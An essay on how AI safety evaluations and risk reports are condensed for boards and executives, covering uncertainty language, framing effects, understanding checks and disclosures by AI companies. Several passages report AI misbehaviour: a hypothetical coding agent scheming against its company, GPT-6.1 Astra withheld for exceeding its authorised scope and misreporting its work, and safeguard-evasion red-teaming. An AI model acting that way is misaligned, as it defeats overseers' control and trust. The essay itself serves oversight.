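In September 2002, the British government published a dossier on Iraq's weapons of mass destruction to support its policy towards Iraq. Lord Butler's *Review of Intelligence on Weapons of Mass Destruction* (2004) compared the dossier with the confidential assessments of the Joint Intelligence Committee, which evaluates intelligence for ministers.

In March 2002, the committee had described the intelligence on Iraq's weapons as "sporadic and patchy". In August, it wrote that it knew little about Iraq's work on chemical and biological weapons since late 1998. The dossier gave readers much less sense of these limits. In the foreword, Prime Minister Tony Blair wrote that the intelligence had established "beyond doubt" that Saddam Hussein had continued to produce such weapons. After the 2003 invasion, inspectors found no stockpiles.

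The best-known claim was that Iraq could have some of its weapons ready within 45 minutes of an order. The intelligence was thought to refer to short-range battlefield weapons, but the dossier didn't mention this, so readers could imagine missiles aimed at distant cities. Butler concluded that the committee should not have included the claim in its own assessment or the dossier without explaining what it was believed to refer to.

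Brevity is a poor explanation for leaving out the warnings, because the dossier was about 50 pages long and had room for one more sentence. Butler put more emphasis on the dossier's purpose. The government wanted a document it could use to argue for its policy, which strained the committee's usual neutrality. He found no evidence of deliberate distortion in the committee's assessments, and judged that the dossier went to the outer limits of the available intelligence but not beyond them. But he called the loss of the warnings a serious weakness, because readers could easily think the intelligence was fuller and firmer than it was.

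So a summary can mislead even if each of its claims is defensible. To catch the problem, someone had to compare the dossier with the assessments and look for missing warnings, because checking the claims one at a time would not have revealed it.

### Four ratings instead of one

AI companies also shorten results for the public. Samadi (2026), in *When an Evaluation Becomes a Claim*, looks at how OpenAI reported the persuasive abilities of GPT-4o, a model from 2024. The published scorecard gave a single rating, "Medium". Below it, OpenAI explained that the model's written persuasion had "marginally" crossed from low to medium risk, and that its voice persuasion was low risk.

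Here the short version may make the model look more worrying than the evidence does. An executive deciding about a voice product could easily apply the "Medium" rating to it, even though the voice tests gave a different result. Samadi's article is a close reading of documents and doesn't show that anyone was misled. Most of what Samadi wants a public claim to keep, such as the state of the safeguards and the remaining uncertainty, belongs in any handoff document. The document should also say what the testers compared the model with. OpenAI compared GPT-4o's persuasion with that of human writers and speakers, and a reader who sees only "Medium" can't tell how the model did against them.

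Barrett and colleagues propose replacing the single rating with a chart of four ratings: the quality of the evidence, the quality of the argument, the degree of scientific agreement, and confidence in the conclusion, given as a number. Agreement counts as high only if people with different incentives, such as the developer and a regulator, have examined the case thoroughly. Short text beside the chart clarifies the ratings. Here is an invented example for the earlier claim that a company's staff could take a model offline within a day.

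| Factor | Rating | Text beside it |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence | Weak | One drill, which staff knew about a week ahead |
| Argument | Incomplete | Nobody has explained why an announced drill resembles an emergency |
| Agreement | Low | Only the company's own staff have reviewed the claim |
| Confidence | 65% | An unannounced drill would raise this to 85% if it succeeded and lower it to 40% if it failed |

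The right-hand column also points to the next step, an unannounced drill.

The chart can also mislead, because a reader may average the four ratings and feel reassured by three good ones. But strong evidence can't make up for a broken argument, so the worst rating should get the most attention. In Barrett and colleagues' example, the numerical confidence is low, and they expect this would rightly prompt questions from the decision maker.

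They also want the text to define the claim's key terms, such as "system" and "unacceptable risk". It can include a *sentencing statement*, an idea they take from Bloomfield and Rushby. The evaluator gives a judgement in the first person and explains why it is sound, which doubts the evaluator explored and what evidence would disprove it. This makes it harder for anyone to pass on a verdict they haven't thought through.

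Barrett and colleagues proposed the chart but did not test it. They recommend that others test such visuals in a randomised trial with different audiences, and that the designers stay out of the feedback rounds. They caution that a one-page version of a safety case must stay true to the original argument while emphasising the parts that matter most to its reader.

### How US intelligence analysts express doubt

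American intelligence analysts write short reports for very senior readers, and their rules are public. Intelligence Community Directive 203 (ICD 203), issued in 2007 and revised in 2015, requires analysts to distinguish what their sources reported from what they themselves assume or conclude. If the whole argument depends on an assumption, they must state it and explain what would follow if it were wrong. Where appropriate, they should also list signs that would change their judgement, much like the lapse conditions in a handoff document.

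An AI summary that followed this rule might read: "The model failed all 12 attempts to break into the test network. We assume that real networks are at least as well defended. If many are not, the model may be able to break into some of them." The first sentence is evidence and the second is an assumption. A shorter version could easily merge them into "the model can't break into real networks".

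The directive also fixes the meaning of words for probability.

| Term | Chance |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

The lowest answer in Anthropic's survey about Opus 4.6, "<50%", covers the scale's first three terms and half of the fourth. But even this scale is too coarse for catastrophes. A decision maker might accept a 1% chance that a model will miss a deadline, but not a 1% chance that it will cause a thousand deaths, and the scale has no term for probabilities below 1%. It works better for questions such as whether a model will cross a threshold by spring.

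Finally, ICD 203 separates *likelihood*, how probable an event is, from *confidence*, how good the basis for the judgement is. For example, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads, and anyone can say so with high confidence. Someone predicting a match between two boxers they know nothing about may also say 50%, but with low confidence. Watching a video of the boxers could change that estimate a lot, while studying the coin further would not change the estimate for heads.

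The same distinction tells an executive whether to pay for more tests. If the experts put the chance that a model crosses a threshold at 20% after months of careful work, another week of testing will probably change little. If the 20% is a guess after one afternoon, the week could be well worth it. The directive forbids analysts to put a confidence level and a likelihood in the same sentence, because "we have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" invites readers to mix up the two. (The percentages that Barrett and colleagues call confidence are closer to what ICD 203 calls likelihood.)

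### Experiments on words, framing and pictures

A standard vocabulary only helps if readers know it. In *Verbal probabilities*, Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019) gave 924 people statements that used the ICD 203 terms and asked what probabilities they took the terms to mean. Without guidance, their answers matched the official ranges 32% of the time on average. When the range was in brackets right after the term, as in "very unlikely (5–20%)", the match rose to 66%. A table that people could click to open, or a note that appeared when they hovered over the term, brought no substantial improvement.

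So the number belongs in the sentence, and a glossary at the back of a board paper probably won't help readers much. Even with the number in brackets, a third of the answers were inaccurate.

Readers also tend to take probability terms as closer to 50% than experts intend. Budescu, Por and colleagues (2014), in *The interpretation of IPCC probabilistic statements around the world*, found this pattern overall when they studied how people in 24 countries understood the terms in reports on climate change. Putting numbers next to the words reduced the problem. A board could therefore overestimate a risk that experts call "very unlikely" and underestimate one they call "very likely".

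Two descriptions of the same numbers can also lead to different choices. McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982), in *On the Elicitation of Preferences for Alternative Therapies*, asked people to choose between surgery and radiation for lung cancer. Out of 100 patients, 10 die during or soon after surgery and none during radiation, but more of the surgery patients are alive five years later. When the results were given as survival figures, 18% of people chose radiation, compared with 44% when the same results were given as deaths. The wording affected doctors at least as much as patients, so expertise does not seem to protect people from this effect.

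Barrett and colleagues recommend framing AI risks negatively, for example as "a 10% chance of harm" instead of "a 90% chance of no harm". They reason that positive framing may encourage people to take risks, and cite medical research in which patients were more willing to accept a drug described in positive terms.

But negative framing does not always make people cautious. In an experiment in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), Tversky and Kahneman described a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group chose between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, and 72% chose the certain option. Another group chose between the same options described in terms of deaths, with either 400 people dying for certain or a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. Only 22% of that group chose the certain option.

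If a memo describes delaying a model as a certain loss of $50 million, and releasing it as a small chance of a larger loss, the framing could push a board towards taking the risk. It is safer to give both sides of a figure, as in "Of 1,000 attacks, we expect 10 to succeed and 990 to fail", which adds only a few words.

The evidence on pictures is also mixed. Barrett and colleagues suggest showing risk as a probability curve, although their own analysis could not supply the numbers for one. A curve contains more information than "a 10% risk", but readers have to judge areas under a line. *When (ish) is My Bus?* (Kay, Kola and colleagues, 2016) compared such curves with *quantile dotplots*, which show equally likely outcomes as dots that people can count. People's probability estimates varied about 1.15 times less with the dots than with the curve, which is a small improvement.

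In *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018) then tested decisions by having people choose when to leave for a bus and rewarding better choices with higher earnings. People shown 50 dots earned 97% of the best possible amount on average, 5 percentage points more than people shown only a single predicted time. They also did better than people given a written description of the uncertainty.

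None of these people were board members deciding about an AI model, and catching a bus is a decision most people have practised. There is also plenty of data on bus arrivals. If the probability of a catastrophe is mainly guesswork, a neat picture with 50 dots can make it look like a measurement, so the source of the numbers should appear directly below the picture.

### A test for every cut

Good wording doesn't make up for cutting a sentence that the decision depends on. Before cutting a sentence, the writer can ask whether the decision would change if that sentence were false.

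The last line of the Columbia slide reported that the tests had used much smaller pieces of foam than the one that hit the wing. The managers therefore had almost no reason to trust the model, whereas tests with foam as large as that piece would have given them some. The line had to stay for that reason, and it should have been the headline.

The earlier example of a hypothetical AI assistant that could help a novice cause large-scale harm also illustrates how this works for a whole summary. A member of the safety team has cut the full case to ten lines for the board.

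| Draft line | If it were false | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1. The board must decide whether to release the assistant to the public on 1 June, in text and voice. | A small trial would require less evidence | Keep |
| 2. We estimate that it would add $60 million a year in expected harm; our limit is $100 million. | Above the limit, the company could not release it | Keep |
| 3. The safeguards add 60 days to the 30 that a novice would otherwise need. | With a shorter delay, more attackers would last long enough to succeed | Keep |
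| 4. Twelve specialists spent six weeks trying to get past the safeguards. | Ten specialists would be fine, but one person for an afternoon would make line 3 worthless | Keep |
| 5. We assume that 5% of attempts last 90 days. Above 7%, the harm would exceed our limit. | At 10%, the added harm would be $160 million | Keep |
| 6. The 5% is the average of five experts' guesses, which range from 2% to 11%. | If all five had said 5%, the board would have less reason to wait | Keep |
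| 7. Our developers spent eight months building the safeguards. | No change, because the specialists tested the finished safeguards | Cut |
| 8. Nobody has tested the safeguards in voice conversations. | If someone had, with good results, the board could release the voice version too | Keep |
| 9. This safety case follows our standard template. | No change | Cut |
| 10. If someone finds a faster way past the safeguards, we can restrict access within a month. | Without this option, the board might start with a few vetted customers | Keep |

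Lines 5 and 6 are the most valuable in the summary. If the expert who guessed 11% is right, the added harm would be $180 million, well above the limit. A board that saw only line 2 would think the added harm was $40 million below the limit. If it saw every line, it might release only the text version or ask for better evidence on how long attackers persist.

Cutting lines 7 and 9 makes room for two facts from the full case that the writer left out of the draft. The first is that a specialist using stolen accounts got past the safeguards with a delay of only 20 days instead of 60. The second is that an outside reviewer asked for two more weeks of testing and the company refused. Both easily pass the test for inclusion. The writer may have omitted them by mistake, but a board member who found out later could reasonably wonder whether it was deliberate.

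The test can fail if the writer applies it to only one sentence at a time. Suppose the expected harm is $40 million below the company's limit, and the full case contains five minor assumptions, each of which would add $10 million if it were false. The writer cuts all five because none of them alone would take the total above the limit, but if all five are false, they add $50 million. The summary needs a line such as "Five smaller assumptions could together take us over the limit", with page references to the full case.

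It also matters who shortens the case, because someone already sure that the system is safe, as people were about the Nimrod, will find few sentences that could change the decision. The company can give the full case and the draft summary to somebody who disagrees with the conclusion, and let that person restore up to three sentences. This would also offer some protection against pressure, because the author would no longer make the final choice about what to leave out.

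The writer also has to know what would change the decision, and can ask. If a director says beforehand that she would not release anything unless its safeguards had been tested in voice conversations, the writer moves line 8 to the top.

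## Making the decision and recording what it rested on

A signature on a handoff document shows that someone approved a model, but not whether they understood the experts' reasons or which doubts they accepted. Anyone who later wants to apply the result to another model, or find out why it was wrong, will need to know both.

### The sentencing statement

A decision maker can also write the sentencing statement that Bloomfield and Rushby propose, a first-person judgement with its reasons, the doubts explored and what would disprove it. In the 27-of-50 example, the head of research might write this after the team has rerun the six crashed tasks:

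> I accept the claim that the model scores below 60%, and I approve access for all research staff. My main doubt was about the six crashes, so I waited for the reruns. The model solved one of the six, which brings its score to 28 out of 50, or 56%. The margin of error still includes 60%. I accept that because the threshold is only an early warning and our full assessment starts in May anyway. One team member thinks the tasks have unrealistically clear instructions. I agree, but vague instructions would probably make real projects harder for the model. I will withdraw my approval if anyone trains the model further or gives it better tools.

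If the company cancels the assessment in May, anyone who reads this can see that the approval has lost one of its reasons.

However, the head of research could have asked the test team or a language model to write the statement, then signed it without following the argument.

### Four things to understand

In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) propose a way to check whether the decision maker has understood. They worry that companies are under pressure to decide quickly, and that AI can now write documents that seem coherent even if nobody involved understands them. A good safety case used to be evidence that at least the people who wrote it understood the system, but it no longer is if a model wrote it.

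Their method, from August 2026, draws on the philosopher Catherine Elgin, for whom understanding a subject includes being able to draw new conclusions from it and perhaps act on them. A decision maker has to understand four things, shown here for the head of research:

- The *safety justification* is the argument and its evidence. Why is a score below 60% a reason to go ahead?
- The *system in context* is the model and its surroundings. Which tools will it have, and what can staff do with it?
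- The *decision in its frame* is what the decision is for and what follows if it is wrong. Could the company withdraw access after a week without lasting damage?
- *Frame selection* is the choice of options. Why choose between giving access to everyone on Monday and waiting, when ten researchers could try the model first?

The head of research could understand the argument, the system and the consequences perfectly and still decide badly, because nobody had thought of the option of starting with ten people. The method therefore makes frame selection a requirement, and decision makers who can't explain why these are the right options don't have sufficient understanding, however well they understand the rest.

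The experts prepare an *Understanding Basis*, which is a safety case with extra checks that the argument is coherent, that evidence supports it, and that it agrees with what people outside the project know. They also look for *felicitous falsehoods*, simplifications that aren't literally true but make the subject easier to understand. One in the earlier misuse example is that a novice needs all 300 answers to succeed. That is close enough to the truth if attackers rarely succeed with fewer, but not if 50 well-chosen answers would be enough.

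An argument can also be suspiciously coherent. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether the writers excluded awkward facts, played down disagreement among experts, or drew the system's boundary so narrowly that the problems fell outside it.

### Five abilities that show understanding

The decision maker's own document is the *Personal Understanding Statement*. Its main claim is "My understanding is sufficient to make decision D", and the evidence for it is what the decision maker can do. The questions below are invented for the 27-of-50 example as it stood before the reruns.

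| Ability | Question for the head of research | An answer that shows understanding |
|---|---|---|
| Reason | Why does the model count as below the threshold? | The standard rules treat a crashed attempt as a failure |
| Explain | Can you tell a colleague about the result without notes? | The colleague can repeat the main point afterwards, including the crashes |
| Predict | What happens if the model solves three of the six crashed tasks? | It reaches 30 out of 50, exactly 60%, so we need a full assessment |
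| Challenge | What is the best reason to distrust the score? | The model had one attempt per task, but staff can let it try again |
| Revise | What would make the case for access stronger? | Rerun the six tasks, and allow as many attempts as staff will have |

Someone who had only memorised "54%, pass" could not answer any of these. The questions take a few minutes, and a wrong answer shows the test team what they still have to explain.

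Barrett and colleagues also devised harder tests. In one, an expert plants errors in an analysis of the system without revealing how many, and the decision maker has to find them. In another, the decision maker writes down a prediction of each new test result before it arrives, then compares the two.

### What the decision maker takes on trust

No executive can reconstruct every part of a long safety case, so the decision maker declares one of two positions on each part. *Direct grasp* means they can reconstruct, explain and defend the part themselves. *Warranted deference* requires them to know what the part does in the argument and to state why they trust the people who produced it.

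Deference can pass through several people. A chief executive may rely on a technology chief, who relies on a head of research, who relies on the safety engineers. Barrett and colleagues leave open how the chief executive could show that such a chain is justified. One of their test questions is a good starting point: what would you do if you learned that the people you relied on had not understood the risk either?

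The decision maker lists whatever they don't understand in a *residual-incomprehension register*. For each entry, they record how well they understand the point and whether their decision depends on understanding it. If it doesn't, they record the gap and move on. If it does, they can learn enough to understand the point, defer and state their grounds, or decline to decide.

Here are three invented entries for a chief executive deciding whether to release the AI assistant from the misuse example. The assistant's safeguards add 60 days to a novice's work, and the company's limit is $100 million a year in added expected harm.

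| Item | How well do I understand it? | Does the decision depend on it? | What I will do |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the safeguards recognise a harmful request | Its role only | No, only the delay they cause | Nothing further |
| How the specialists measured the 60-day delay | Its role only | Yes, a much shorter delay would put us over the limit | Defer: an outside reviewer with no stake in the release checked the logs and repeated part of the test |
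| Why we assume that 5% of attempts last 90 days | Partially | Yes, above 7% we are over the limit | Close the gap: question the five experts, and don't release until I have their reasons |

The last entry is the most useful because it stops the release. The chief executive had never understood the 5%, and if only a signature had been required, they could have approved the assistant without anyone finding out.

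The decision maker also records any unease about the case, even if they can't yet explain it. Someone then looks for the cause, and if the unease remains, it becomes a defeater.

The decision maker and the experts pass their documents back and forth until the decision maker's understanding is sufficient, sufficient with reservations, or insufficient.

### Two trials, and tests that nobody took

Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary company, RobotCorp, whose robots share workspaces with people. Its chief executive wants programmers to use a coding agent based on Gemini 2.5. The agent might write harmful code by mistake or through scheming, and the company has set a $10 million limit on the resulting damage. Four people with backgrounds in safety engineering, decision strategy, autonomous vehicles and philosophy spent 12 weeks playing the experts and the decision maker.

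They soon found that they couldn't justify deploying the agent across the company, so they limited it to product developers and added controls, including a review of every code change and physical safeguards on the robots. Finally, they changed what the head of product development would decide, from whether to approve the agent to whether to pay for building and testing the controls.

Barrett and colleagues say their main finding is that checking for understanding improved the system and the decision. But an ordinary safety review might have led to the same changes. Several of the problems that started the process came from an earlier review of Google DeepMind's safety case, and there was no second team for comparison.

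The check against outside knowledge has better support. When the team compared its argument with British government guidance on employees who turn against their employer, it noticed that its safety case had left out two possibilities, that the agent might influence staff and that it might help an outside attacker get into the company's systems.

The evidence on the decision maker's side is much weaker. The team devised 33 tests of understanding but, as Barrett and colleagues acknowledge, did not try any of them on executives or on themselves. So nobody knows whether the tests can distinguish a person who understands a safety case from one who has merely read it. Each team member also covered only one of the four things to understand, so nobody had to show that they understood the whole.

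The team's registers contain ten gaps, and the investment decision depended on seven. For six of those, the team recorded no clear choice between closing the gap, deferring and declining to decide. One of the six is the reasoning behind the company's target of a 1 in 10,000 chance of unacceptable harm, which the person filling in the register did not understand at all. Under the method's rules, the decision should have waited. This was a draft exercise, but a real company in a hurry could easily fill in its register the same way. Still, writing the statements made team members admit gaps in their understanding of a case they had worked on.

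The second trial, a sketch, applied the method to the argument in Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that building superintelligent AI with current techniques would lead to catastrophe. Barrett and colleagues divided the argument into four claims: such an AI is within reach, it would not share human goals, it would overpower human control, and there would be no second chance.

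The book calls for an international treaty to stop development of the technology. The decision to adopt one rests on two more claims, that a treaty is the best way to prevent the catastrophe and that governments must act now. Barrett and colleagues found that the book's arguments for these claims are far less complete than its case for catastrophe. A minister who understood only the case for catastrophe would not yet be ready to decide on the treaty.

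### How an objection reaches the board

Even a decision maker who understands the case can be wrong, and someone on the staff may know why. Anthropic's policy lets staff report possible breaches of it, anonymously if they wish. They can choose among several recipients, including the Responsible Scaling Officer and an executive who doesn't report to that officer. If the report is about the officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. The company has to investigate, document its findings and protect the person who reported from retaliation. The board gets a quarterly update on all reports, substantiated or not, and prompt notice of any substantiated report that involves a material safety risk.

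This helps an employee who discovers that the company skipped a required step, but it helps less if the company took every required step and drew the wrong conclusion, because that isn't a breach. An employee who thinks the conclusion is wrong can still use the internal comments on the Risk Report, which also reach the board.

Anthropic's staff had such a disagreement over the August 2026 Risk Report, in which the company raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, senior people argued on both sides. Anthropic wrote that its arguments probably still supported "very low", but that incidents in cybersecurity tests had made the company less certain.

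The disagreement became public through a review by a copy of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. Anthropic gave it access to internal messages, documents and code, and had it check the draft for omissions and misrepresentations. The review took 24 minutes. Anthropic published the criticisms, one of which was that a section was more reassuring than the full record supported. It called them fair but did not have time to address them in more detail before publication.

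The reviewer was one of the company's own models, assessing a report about those models. Barrett and colleagues recommend that if an AI system takes part in its own assessment, the safety case should address how much its contribution is worth as evidence.

Staff concerns can also reach the public through the press. In a November article for Axios, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) reported that many employees of the two companies no longer believed their most powerful internal models could be safely released. Mills spoke to more than two dozen people familiar with the debates. Some thought the problem could be fixed, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Employees feared that executives would put profits ahead of safety.

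OpenAI responded that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic replied that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe, and that the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt its own interests.

Because the sources are anonymous, outsiders can't judge how common these views are. A board would also find it hard to act on a general fear that the models are too powerful. It can do more with an objection that names the disputed claim, the reason, and the evidence that would settle it. An employee of the company with the AI assistant might write:

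> I think 11% of attempts would last 90 days, not 5%, because the people we worry about most have already spent years on their plans. The added harm would then be $180 million, well above our limit. Interviews with investigators who have handled such cases could change my mind.

The board should receive the objection in the employee's own words, along with the chief executive's answer. If the chief executive rewrites the objection as "some staff raised questions about attacker persistence", the board won't see the employee's reason or the $180 million figure.

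### What OpenAI said about GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release its model GPT-6.1 Astra. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*, Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said this was because the model fell short at staying within the scope of what it was authorised to do and at telling users what kind of work it had done. Jain also described a trade-off between two things OpenAI wants from a model, staying within its limits and persisting when a task becomes difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was better than earlier models at persisting.

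This shows readers what kind of problem OpenAI found, which a verdict alone would not. The trade-off also suggests a cause. A model that tries harder to finish a task may be more likely to bypass a deliberate obstacle.

But the statement doesn't include test results, the threshold for meeting the bar, or how far the model fell short. If OpenAI later releases a successor that "meets the bar", the public won't be able to tell from this statement whether the model improved or OpenAI changed the bar. Customers also can't tell how the earlier GPT-6 Astra, which they already use, compares on either problem.

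A company needs less justification for withholding a model than for releasing it, since withholding it by mistake is unlikely to hurt the public. The reasons for withholding it still matter if the company uses the model internally, because a model that exceeds its authority could do so on the company's computers. Whoever approves internal access therefore needs the test results as much as whoever decides on release.

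### When a customer inherits the result

A result often outlives the decision it was for. RobotCorp, for example, hoped to reuse Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was incapable of causing severe harm through scheming. Barrett and colleagues found three obstacles:

- The claim was about use inside Google, and it relied on Google's oversight of the model. RobotCorp would get the model without the oversight.
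- Google DeepMind had not defined severe harm, and the earlier review had assumed losses of more than $1 billion. RobotCorp's limit was a hundredth of that.
- The argument still had unresolved defeaters.

A customer who received only the conclusion that the model can't cause severe harm would have seen none of these. Google DeepMind presented the argument as a case about the model's inability, but Barrett and colleagues argue that its dependence on oversight makes it a case about control.

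Suppose that 25 of the 60 days the AI assistant's safeguards add come from banning accounts, and that another company wants to resell the assistant without bans. A novice using the reseller would need 65 days instead of 90. If 10% of attempts last 65 days, the added harm would be $160 million a year instead of $60 million, and attackers would have a strong reason to use the reseller. The red team's results would still be correct, but the company couldn't apply the conclusion to the reseller.

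Makers of safety-critical parts for cars and railways already deal with this problem by stating the conditions under which a part is safe. Barrett and colleagues want AI developers to do the same. A developer would list its assumptions about how customers use the model, describe the known ways it can fail, and specify the model version and setup used for each test result. They acknowledge that developers will probably no longer be able to argue that the most capable models are safe because they are unable to cause harm, so customers would also need help designing their own controls.

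### Keeping a safety case current

RobotCorp's safety case covers three months, but only for a stated combination of model version, surrounding software and permissions. If any of these changes, the agent may not add code to the company's products until the team has revalidated it, though it can still propose changes. Standards for car software and self-driving vehicles impose a similar duty when a system changes.

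This rule covers only changes that somebody makes. One team member worried that the agent could become more capable by learning about the code and its reviewers, without any update that would trigger a new check. To address this, a company could also repeat the tests on fixed dates.

An update may also come too late to prevent some of the harm. If RobotCorp discovers that the agent is scheming, it can shut the agent down, but the agent's code may already be running in robots that customers have bought. The company plans to trace everything the agent contributed since the last version known to be clean, pull it from unfinished products, and audit the products already sold, with a recall if necessary. In its register, the team questions whether this would work on a large scale, and notes that the investment decision doesn't depend on the answer but a later decision to deploy the agent would.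 So whoever makes that later decision can't just copy the earlier register.

### The rating that Anthropic corrected

The August 2026 Risk Report gives an example of a company reopening an old finding. Anthropic's policy requires each report to describe notable cases where the company's practice differed from what its previous report described, and what they meant for the level of risk.

The case concerned *classifiers*, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone make a biological weapon. According to The Next Web, the classifiers did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where outside contractors chat with Anthropic's models to help improve them. The gap involved about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the company's normal checks could not reveal the problem.

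In February, in the middle of this period, Anthropic rated the risk "very low". It had not considered the contractor platforms in its report that month. In August, it concluded that the February rating should have been "low". ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) also links the correction to the classifier gap and places it in the category of known, rather than novel, chemical and biological weapons.

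To look for misuse, Anthropic then had a model check everything the contractors had written. The model flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62 and 30 randomly chosen red-teaming conversations, and found no clearly concerning misuse. Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk.

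The red-teaming conversations deserved a closer look because Anthropic wrote that someone with bad intentions could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, for example as a red-teamer. If four of the 378 conversations were real attempts at misuse, and staff picked their 30 at random from the 378, they would have missed all four about 72% of the time.

The February rating depended on an unwritten assumption that the classifiers covered everyone who could talk to the models freely. Writing it down would not have revealed the faulty setting, but it would have given reviewers a claim to check, and one of them might have asked who was exempt. Anthropic concluded more broadly that other problems of this kind, still unknown to it, were now more likely.

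The correction also took a while to reach the public, as the gap ended in April and the report came out on 14 August. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, the blogger thezvi says he had expected mistakes at least this bad, but had not expected the company to disclose them all. He assumes that Anthropic did not leave out the worst, which outsiders can't check. The Long-Term Benefit Trust could have asked for an outside review, but The Next Web reports that it had not.

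A finding can also change its meaning without changing its wording if the threshold behind it is redefined. In May, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons from AI that could "significantly help" an attacker to AI that could "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. The Next Web reports that Anthropic believes its models may give relevant attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. A table that showed only "threshold not crossed" for February and August would hide this change. The August entry should include the new definition and a note on whether the models would have crossed the old threshold.
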